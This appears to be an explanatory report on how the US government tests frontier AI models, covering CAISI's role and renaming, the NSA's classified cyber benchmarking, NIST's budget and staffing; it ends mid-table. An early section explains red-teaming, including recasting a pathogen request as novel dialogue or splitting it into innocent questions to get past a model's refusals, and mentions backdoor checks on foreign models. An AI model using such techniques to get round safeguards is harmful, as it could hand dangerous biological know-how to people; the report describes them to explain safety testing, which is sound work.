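# Federal funding for government evaluation of AI training, red-teaming and testing in the United States

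## Who in the US government tests frontier AI, and what does the testing involve?

The United States government tests some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems for abilities that could endanger national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does most of the civilian testing. Since autumn 2026 the office has officially had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for intercepting and protecting communications, is in charge of classified tests of cyber ability. No federal law requires companies to give either of them an unreleased model, so what the government learns depends on what developers agree to show it as well as on its money and staff.

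### How developers make and release a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The developer first feeds the network text, computer code and often images, and has it repeatedly predict the next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips and produces a network that can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and programming or mathematics problems where a computer can check the result. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, which are intermediate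 versions of the model.

Developers test their models during this work and again at the end. They also add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering out certain questions and answers. A closed model then stays on the company's servers, and customers use it over the internet, sometimes after a period when only selected partners have access. For an open-weight model, the company publishes files that anyone can download, alter and run, and it cannot recall them. Government testers need the developer's cooperation to get access to any model before release, but they can test a published open-weight model without asking.

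An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. In a cyber evaluation, testers typically have a model try to break into practice computers with known weaknesses and count how many it gets into. In an evaluation of "uplift", researchers measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. CAISI is accepting public comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

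In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find the weaknesses first. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, for example, a red-teamer might rewrite the request as dialogue in a novel, or split it into a dozen innocent-looking questions, and record which approach works. This tests the safeguards, but to learn what the model could do without them, testers need a version with the safeguards off. Under CAISI's newer agreements, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

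A training process assessment covers how a model is made, including its data, training methods, intermediate versions and security. An assessor might search the training data for questions from a later test, because a model that has trained on the answers will look more able than it is. CAISI has published a related set of key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but these are advice to developers and don't involve inspecting training runs.

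### CAISI and its three names

The office was founded as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month the Federal Register published President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on safe and trustworthy AI. It was part of NIST and had no direct regulatory authority, as the EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) notes, so it had to work through agreements. The first two, reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

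President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. CAISI nevertheless kept responsibility for testing models and stayed within NIST.

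On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its list of partners, bringing the number of large developers with announced agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research" on capabilities and security. CAISI had already renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that both were still in effect (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

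CAISI got its third name because the government changed its term for AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order that appears on the White House's page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but federal documents now use it for ordinary AI as well. Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

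The center's duties hardly changed when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists them almost word for word as Lutnick's 2025 statement did, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biological agents and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including whether an adversary's model contains backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that its maker or an attacker can trigger later. This work includes the assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

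CAISI also has duties less related to testing. It helps write security guidelines and voluntary standards, coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and represents American interests abroad against what NIST's page calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Nothing in the list of duties lets CAISI demand a model, enter a company or delay a release, and the list doesn't mention inspection of training. CAISI's allocation is about $10 million a year.

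### Executive Order 14409

The classified testing is based on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns defending government computers against attack. In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for access to models. The order gives NIST a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

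A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare one model with another. The agencies are to use theirs to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The definition considers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model with dangerous virology knowledge but mediocre hacking skills.

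Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. Their early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

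The order sets a maximum of 30 days for government access but no minimum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within the framework. The access period comes before the handover to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between that handover and public release. Press accounts often shorten this to a 30-day review before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, described access for 30 days "prior to publication".

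Breaking Defense also argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the otherwise voluntary system. This is partly right, because the NSA does not need anyone's consent to benchmark a model it can obtain. But under the order, it cannot test an unreleased closed model unless the developer offers access. The label "covered" creates no legal duty and identifies the models that the government would like to see early.

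Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned, and the public cannot comment on them as it would on an ordinary federal standard. The order eases this slightly, since agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and a developer can ask about its own model. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The order's text supports this reading, because every official the director must consult belongs to the executive branch. Liu adds that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

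The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was final, but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still not public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open models. CAISI can still download and test such a model on the day of its release, but by then everybody else can too, so a warning would come too late to keep the weights private.

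### What is voluntary and what is compulsory

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for government testing before release. CAISI works by agreement, and under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in that section may be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order's binding instructions apply to federal agencies, which had deadlines to meet, and depend on money Congress has already provided. Bills that would require evaluation before deployment remain proposals.

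The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary system could miss a danger if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. That would bring the government closer to examining training, but only to the extent that each company chose to answer.

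On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check those controls and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows for later legislation. Because the auditors answer to the companies' boards, the accord adds a check on developers but does little to expand what federal testers can see.

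The government does have compulsory powers of another kind. In mid-June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI, under government pressure, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both events. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result was in substance a "soft compliance system", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

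Ji's description fits the events of June better than "voluntary" does. Officials can use export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to hold up a model, and that prospect gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with testers. Still, these controls don't give officials a general right to examine a model before release, let alone its training. Five Democratic senators objected to the approach for a different reason. In a letter to the White House, they argued that companies need clear rules instead of shifting directives, and asked for the standards behind its evaluations and the basis for the action against Anthropic.

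Responsibilities were also still changing late in the year. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared political influence over CAISI's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

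The division of labor in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Body | Part in testing | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, within NIST (Commerce) | Unclassified evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assessments of foreign models; guidelines | None; works by voluntary agreement |
| NSA (Defense) | Classified cyber benchmarking; its director determines which models count as "covered" | Can label a model, but the order gives no right to an unreleased one |
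| Treasury and CISA (Homeland Security) | Joint design of the benchmarking process and access framework with the NSA | None under the order |
| Energy Department and intelligence agencies | Work with CAISI on evaluation methods and assessments | None through CAISI |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | No testing role in the order | Can restrict distribution through export controls |
| Developers | Test their own models and decide whether to give the government early access | Not applicable |

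## How does Congress fund this work, and how much has it provided?

CAISI has no budget account of its own. Its money comes from NIST's AI line, which is part of the agency's main laboratory account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. Congress funds that account with a lump sum in the annual spending bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. The Senate's FY2027 version of the bill totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. CAISI's allocation of about $10 million is roughly 1/8,000 of that amount.

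### From the request to the contract

A law that authorizes a program sets it up and may name a funding level, but it provides no money. For that, Congress must pass an appropriation, which lets an agency spend a given sum for a given purpose and period. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 (Roll Call, 2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress can also fund a program that no statute establishes, as it has already done with CAISI.

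An agency starts work on its budget request well over a year before it can spend the money. NIST first sends its request to the Commerce Department, according to slides dated 16 June 2026 by the agency's budget and policy directors (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The department adjusts the request to fit the administration's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. After further changes at OMB, the president sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The budget cycles overlap, so in June 2026 NIST was spending FY2026 money while Congress considered FY2027 and officials prepared the request for FY2028.

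The president's request has no legal force, and Congress often ignores it. For FY2026, President Trump requested $831.9 million for NIST as part of a much wider cut. His request for all the agencies funded by the same appropriations bill was 17.9% below the previous year's regular funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Appropriators in both chambers refused to cut NIST. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a House panel proposed $1.28 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.605 billion.

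Each committee publishes a report with more detailed instructions than its bill contains. Negotiators then settle the differences between the chambers, both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs it. The negotiators also publish a joint explanatory statement on how they expect agencies to divide the money. The FY2026 act became law in January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funded.

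Even then, an agency cannot start spending until OMB apportions the money, releasing portions for particular periods or projects. The FY2026 act also required a spending plan from NIST, as the consultancy Strategic Partnerships noted. Gates and Szakal list executive branch review of that plan in their June 2026 timeline and in their previous update, dated 27 March. Neither set of slides gives the date the review ended. If it lasted until June, more than eight months of the fiscal year had passed before NIST had a settled plan.

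Obligation is the last step that matters for the budget. An agency obligates money when it makes a legally binding commitment, such as signing a contract for computing time, awarding a grant to a university or employing a scientist for another pay period. The Treasury may not pay the bill until much later, so obligations are the best measure of how much money an agency has put to use in a year. They can differ a good deal from what Congress appropriated.

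### The $10 million ceiling

For FY2026, Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion, including about $1.25 billion for the laboratory account. In the explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget information service Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science. It then said that "up to $10,000,000" was to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

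"No less than" sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research, and "up to" sets a maximum of $10 million for CAISI, the office that tests frontier models. NIST could have followed both instructions by spending $55 million on AI research and nothing on CAISI. If it had spent $20 million of that $55 million on CAISI, it would have exceeded what Congress said it expected. Congress therefore protected NIST's AI research from cuts, but not CAISI. Press accounts that say CAISI "received" $10 million describe a maximum as a grant.

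The ceiling binds NIST less than its wording suggests, because it appears in an explanatory statement, which is not part of the statute. When Congress appropriates a lump sum and states its wishes only in accompanying documents, the agency has no legal duty to follow them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), after the Indian Health Service ended a program for disabled children. Congress had discussed the program in committee documents but had never required it by statute, and the Court held that the decision was the agency's to make.

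Appropriators can make instructions in a committee report binding by referring to them in the bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), its spending bill for FY2027, contains two examples. It reserves $274.6 million of NIST's laboratory account for earmarks, which are outside projects chosen by members of Congress, "in the amounts" listed in a table in the committee's report. That phrase gives the table the force of law. For the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another Commerce agency, the bill requires any departure from the amounts in the report to follow the procedures in section 505. Those procedures govern reprogramming, which is moving money between programs within an account, and require notice to the committees. The paragraph on NIST's laboratories has no such clause about AI and does not mention CAISI.

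In practice, agencies treat the statements as instructions, because the committees write next year's bill and an agency that disregards them can expect less money or stricter text. The committees also measure any later change against the statements. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different spending bill, defines a program, project or activity as any item with a dollar amount in the act or its reports. The committee also asks each agency for an operating plan within 45 days, against which it can measure reprogramming. NIST also consults the appropriations committees. On 8 April 2026, it notified them of a reorganization before carrying it out.

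NIST could therefore probably spend more than $10 million on CAISI without breaking the law, but it would have to tell the committees and take the money from another laboratory program. The ceiling is thus mostly a political limit, and Congress could lift it by writing a larger number, or "no less than", in the next statement, without passing a new program into law.

### Why NIST's figures are a million dollars higher

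NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* doesn't quite match the explanatory statement. It lists $56 million for AI in FY2026 and an "existing base" of $11 million for CAISI.

The $56 million for AI is consistent with the $55 million minimum, although NIST doesn't explain the extra $1 million. The $11 million base is harder to reconcile with the $10 million maximum. NIST may have assigned the extra million to CAISI, which would raise both figures.

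Another explanation is that NIST may have credited CAISI with all of the $0.947 million it adds to the AI line for rising costs in FY2027, before any expansion. CAISI's base would then be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and the increase of $16.053 million would bring it to exactly $27 million. But the $0.947 million is an allowance of about 1.7% for the whole AI line, the same rate NIST applies to quantum science and biotechnology, so most of it should belong to other AI work. NIST's papers do not support either explanation over the other.

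The cost allowance does explain a second discrepancy. In their June slides, Gates and Szakal show CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million, but the budget submission gives $27 million. They attribute the whole $17 million increase in the AI line to CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that July, separates the increase into $0.947 million for rising costs and $16.053 million for CAISI. The $27 million figure is better because it comes from the formal submission.

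### Funding from FY2024 to FY2027

Amounts below are in millions of dollars. A dash marks a missing figure and does not mean zero.

| Fiscal year | Item | President's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | NIST | – | – | – | 1,460.0 |
| | AI line | – | – | – | – |
| | CAISI | – | – | – | – |
| FY2025 | NIST | – | – | – | 1,156.9 |
| | AI line | – | – | – | 51.0 |
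| | CAISI | – | – | – | – |
| FY2026 | NIST | 831.9 | 1,280 | 1,605 | 1,847.1 |
| | AI line | – | – | – | At least 55 (56.0 in NIST's papers) |
| | CAISI | – | – | – | Up to 10 (base of 11 in NIST's papers) |
| FY2027 | NIST | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | – | Not yet enacted |
| | AI line | 73.0 | – | – | Not yet enacted |
| | CAISI | 27 | – | – | Not yet enacted |

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what it can spend on its own research. The budget rose by $690.2 million between FY2025 and FY2026, but earmarks for projects such as a cancer center at the University of Kansas and a research building in Kentucky account for $663.2 million of the rise. Repairs to NIST's own buildings account for another $40.2 million. Gates and Szakal showed in March that funding for the laboratory programs, which include AI, fell by about $13 million to $843.9 million. Congress rejected the president's proposed $150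 million cut to NIST's research, as the Senate Appropriations Committee said, but it did not increase research funding. Any growth at CAISI in FY2026 therefore had to come from a slightly smaller laboratory budget.

The AI figures have gaps partly because NIST has changed how it presents them. Earlier requests divided the laboratory account into laboratory programs, corporate services, and standards coordination. According to the House Science Committee, the FY2027 request replaces these with seven new budget programs and gives AI its own line in the critical and emerging technology program. NIST recalculated the FY2025 and FY2026 figures on the new basis, but not those for FY2024.

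### What the president asked for in FY2027

The president's FY2027 request would cut NIST's funding to $853.9 million, less than half of its FY2026 total. Much of the reduction comes from leaving out earmarks, which presidents do not normally request. The request would also end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers. Within the laboratories, quantum science would lose 32% of its base funding and biotechnology 35%, while the basic measurement work NIST is best known for would lose $52.9 million.

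AI is the only activity in the submission for which NIST requests a program increase. The line would rise from $56 million to $73 million, and all $16.053 million of new money would go to CAISI. NIST would spend $11 million of it on rapid testing of American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models, which NIST describes as "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The House Science Committee's paper calls the $11 million for testing "a base", but this money is separate from CAISI's existing base, which is also $11 million. The total of $27 million includes both.

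About $5.1 million of the increase would cover pay and benefits for 34 new positions. NIST budgets roughly $3 million for research and development contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment. Grants, travel, supplies and payments to other agencies make up the rest. About two-thirds of the increase would therefore go to non-staff costs, which is plausible for an office that relies on computing and specialist contractors.

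The administration thus wants a much smaller NIST with a much larger CAISI inside it. Congress can accept either change without the other. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill keeps the manufacturing program and provides $1.3 billion for NIST. But $274.6 million of this is for earmarks, and without them NIST would get about $1 billion, a cut of some $160 million, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics' news service. Grace Meng and Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrats on the subcommittee and the full committee, objected to the cuts.

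The House provided $725.4 million for the laboratories, the figure that matters for CAISI, which was slightly less than the president's request of $729.2 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the reduction from FY2026 at $119 million. The House could still give CAISI its full increase, but only by accepting cuts elsewhere in the laboratories much like those the administration proposed. If it restored some of the money for quantum science or biotechnology, those fields would compete with AI for the smaller total.

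The House bill has no separate amount for AI, so it does not settle the matter. A recommendation for CAISI would belong in the House Appropriations Committee's report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), which came out on 15 May. The table above omits any figures the committees may have given for CAISI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill much later, on 12 November, along with four others. The text was still a draft for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, and its first page had a June date with the day left blank. The committee supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies in the opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, but only in general terms and without a sum. Any amount either committee recommended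 for CAISI has no effect until both chambers agree on a final act and statement.

### Money left over from FY2025

NIST obligated $38.2 million of the $51 million appropriated for AI in FY2025, or about 75%. For FY2026, it planned to obligate $70 million, more than the $56 million appropriated.

An agency can spend more than its appropriation in this way by carrying over money it did not obligate in earlier years. Most federal money expires if an agency has not obligated it by a certain date, often the end of the fiscal year. The House bill for FY2027, for instance, gives the Commerce Department's office for telecommunications policy until September 2028. NIST's laboratory money is "to remain available until expended", so it has no expiry date and NIST can carry over whatever it has not obligated. NIST carried $81 million in the laboratory account as a whole from FY2025 into FY2026, up from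 $51.2 million a year earlier, and planned to use all of it.

AI contributed far more than its share to that balance. In FY2025, NIST obligated 97% of its appropriation for quantum science and 98% for biotechnology. AI obligations were to exceed the AI appropriation by $14 million in FY2026. That amount is 17% of the account's carryover, while AI receives less than 7% of the laboratory money. The unspent balance from FY2025 accounts for about $12.8 million of it, and the rest presumably came from older balances.

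These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, including its standards and its research on measurement methods, and NIST does not publish obligations for CAISI alone. CAISI may have used its full share in FY2025 while other AI programs fell behind, or it may have caused the shortfall. The 75% figure therefore does not show that CAISI has more money than it can use.

NIST's submission does not explain the shortfall, but it lists 81 posts on the AI line in FY2025 and only 67 full-time equivalents, or full working years of staff time. Empty posts leave salary money unspent and can delay contracts, because somebody has to write the specifications and supervise the work. Congress made matters worse by not finishing that year's funding until March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year. At least for that year, then, the lack of an appropriation did not hold back NIST's AI work as a whole.

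Carryover is also a poor way to fund growth, because an agency can spend it only once. NIST could use money left over from the previous year to buy computing time or a one-year contract, but using it to hire permanent scientists would be rash. Its FY2026 plans fit this pattern. For AI, quantum science and biotechnology combined, NIST expected spending on one category of outside services to rise from $8.6 million to $62.7 million, and pay to rise by less than 8%.

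The FY2027 request would raise NIST's appropriation for AI by 30%, from $56 million to $73 million, but spending on AI would grow by only about $3 million. NIST planned to obligate $70 million in FY2026, partly from carryover, and its FY2027 plan assumes no carryover. Without the requested increase, spending would fall to about $57 million. This comparison assumes that NIST carried out its FY2026 plan, which required spending 83% more than in FY2025. FY2026 ended on 30 September 2026, and the actual figure should appear in the FY2028 request.

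### Stopgaps and shutdowns

When Congress has not passed a full-year appropriation by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, normally at the previous year's rate. It also generally bars them from starting new activities. An existing office, such as CAISI, can continue its work but does not get an increase proposed only in the president's request or a committee bill. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs it considers urgent.

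A stopgap funding resolution lasted all of FY2025. It kept NIST's laboratory programs at $857.2 million, the same as in FY2024, but included no earmarks. NIST's total therefore fell by $303 million from FY2024, without any cut to its research. Congress can still increase funding for programs it favors under a stopgap. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress used this resolution to increase two Justice Department accounts.

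A shutdown is much more disruptive. If an appropriation lapses and no stopgap replaces it, the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from making new commitments or accepting unpaid work, except to protect life and property or where another law allows it. Most affected staff have to stay home. Agencies can sometimes keep a few activities going with unspent money from earlier years, and NIST's laboratory funding can be carried over in this way. FY2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. NIST then operated under a stopgap until its full-year funding arrived in January.

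A six-week delay is disruptive but tolerable for ordinary research. It is a bigger problem for pre-release testing, because developers do not have to postpone a launch until the testers return.

Funding for FY2027 is similarly uncertain. On 1 September 2026 the House passed a continuing resolution that ran through 11 December (ABC News, 2026, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*). The larger decisions would probably depend on who won the November elections (Kalra, 2026, *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*). On 30 November the resolution was keeping the government open (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and none of the full-year bills was ready to replace it. Another lapse would be the third of 2026, although the first two did not affect NIST because it already had its funding for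 the year.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills. He expected another continuing resolution into February or March, possibly with anomalies. The White House sent Congress a list of the additions it wanted, including money for defense, the Golden Dome missile defense project and wildfire fighting. CAISI is not among the items Trapnell names.

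By 7 December, Senate leaders wanted to combine stopgap funding into early 2027 with the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures, while House Republican leaders preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The next day, House appropriators introduced a continuing resolution through 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). Congress still had not agreed on a bill three days before the deadline.

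If the House's date prevailed, funding would stay at the FY2026 rate for the first 170 days of FY2027, giving CAISI about $4.7 million of its $10 million a year. Even if Congress then approved the full request, NIST would have a little over six months left to fill the new posts and sign the contracts. The money has no expiry date, so NIST could still obligate it after September, but the expanded testing would slip into FY2028. If Congress instead extended the FY2026 rate for the whole year without an anomaly, as it did for NIST in FY2025, CAISI would get none of the $16 million.

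## Does the government have the people, and how does it compare with Britain?

CAISI had roughly 30 people in the summer of 2026. By the end of September it had no permanent director and was not hiring. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff and was still recruiting. The president wants to add $16 million to CAISI's budget in FY2027, and about a third of that would go to staff.

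### How many people work at CAISI

The figure of 30 is an estimate, because NIST's budget papers don't give a separate headcount for CAISI. It rests mainly on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's in July 2026. CAISI had at most 33 people if Transformer counted only the 100 or so technical staff in London, but could have had somewhat more if it also counted the British policy and operations teams.

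CAISI's budget suggests a similar staff size. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a federal AI scientist costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million annual budget would pay for 28 people. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money for technology projects. Spread over FY2025 and FY2026, the loan raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year, enough for 42 people. Since CAISI also has to buy computing time and outside expertise, a staff of about 30 is plausible.

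According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, these people work in six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The teams average about five people, so a team can lose about a fifth of its staff when one person resigns. The office also has 17 assignments from the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, so there are fewer than two people per assignment.

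NIST employs many more people across its whole AI budget line than at CAISI alone. The figures below, from NIST's FY2027 budget submission, show posts alongside full-time equivalents (FTE).

| Fiscal year | AI posts | AI FTE | FTE as share of AI posts | Same share, all NIST laboratory programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 (actual) | 81 | 67 | 83% | 83% |
| FY2026 (plan) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 93% |
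| FY2027 (request) | 127 | 111 | 87% | 93% |

NIST reports the same 83% ratio of FTE to posts in FY2025 for AI, quantum science and biotechnology. Ratios this close suggest that NIST spread its vacancies evenly across programs when it recalculated its accounts. If so, the 67 FTE in the FY2025 row may be weak evidence of trouble hiring AI specialists in particular. Empty posts also seem less likely to explain why NIST obligated only 75% of its AI money that year, because quantum science had the same ratio and obligated 97%.

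The AI share was lower in FY2026 because NIST added 12 AI posts that year and expected to fill some of them partway through it. That is also why the FY2027 base includes four more FTE for the same 93 posts. These figures don't show how many of the new posts went to CAISI.

### Directors and departures

Staff began leaving CAISI before the office got that name. CIO Dive noted in June 2025 that key departures and proposed budget cuts had raised doubts about NIST's capacity. NIST then cut its laboratory posts from 2,675 in FY2025 to 2,450 in FY2026. Most of the posts it cut were probably vacant, because it planned for slightly more full-time-equivalent staff in FY2026 than in FY2025. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had lost more people by November 2026 but gave no number.

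In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff, while Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into his tenure. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

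Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Four months later CAISI still had no permanent director, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. CAISI's director normally reports to NIST's director, but Raman now holds both jobs, and NIST has the equivalent of about 2,500 full-time staff. CAISI has nobody whose only job is to hire its people, negotiate with developers and defend its budget.

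In about April, the month the department replaced Burns, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed both points from the news site The Information, which relied on unnamed officials. One of them, a White House official, attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

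That is a reasonable argument for an office that Transformer found had little influence over the June decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But CAISI would lose a lot, because three people are about a tenth of its staff and senior staff are the hardest to replace. The remaining testers would also have an acting director at NIST and former managers in another building.

CAISI still has unusual expertise. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July. The publication Transformer described CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical people in Washington.

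### The 34 posts

For FY2027 NIST wants 34 new posts at CAISI, which would roughly double the office. NIST has already settled the job titles and pay.

| Post | At $143,913 | At $169,279 | At $77,771 |
|---|---|---|---|
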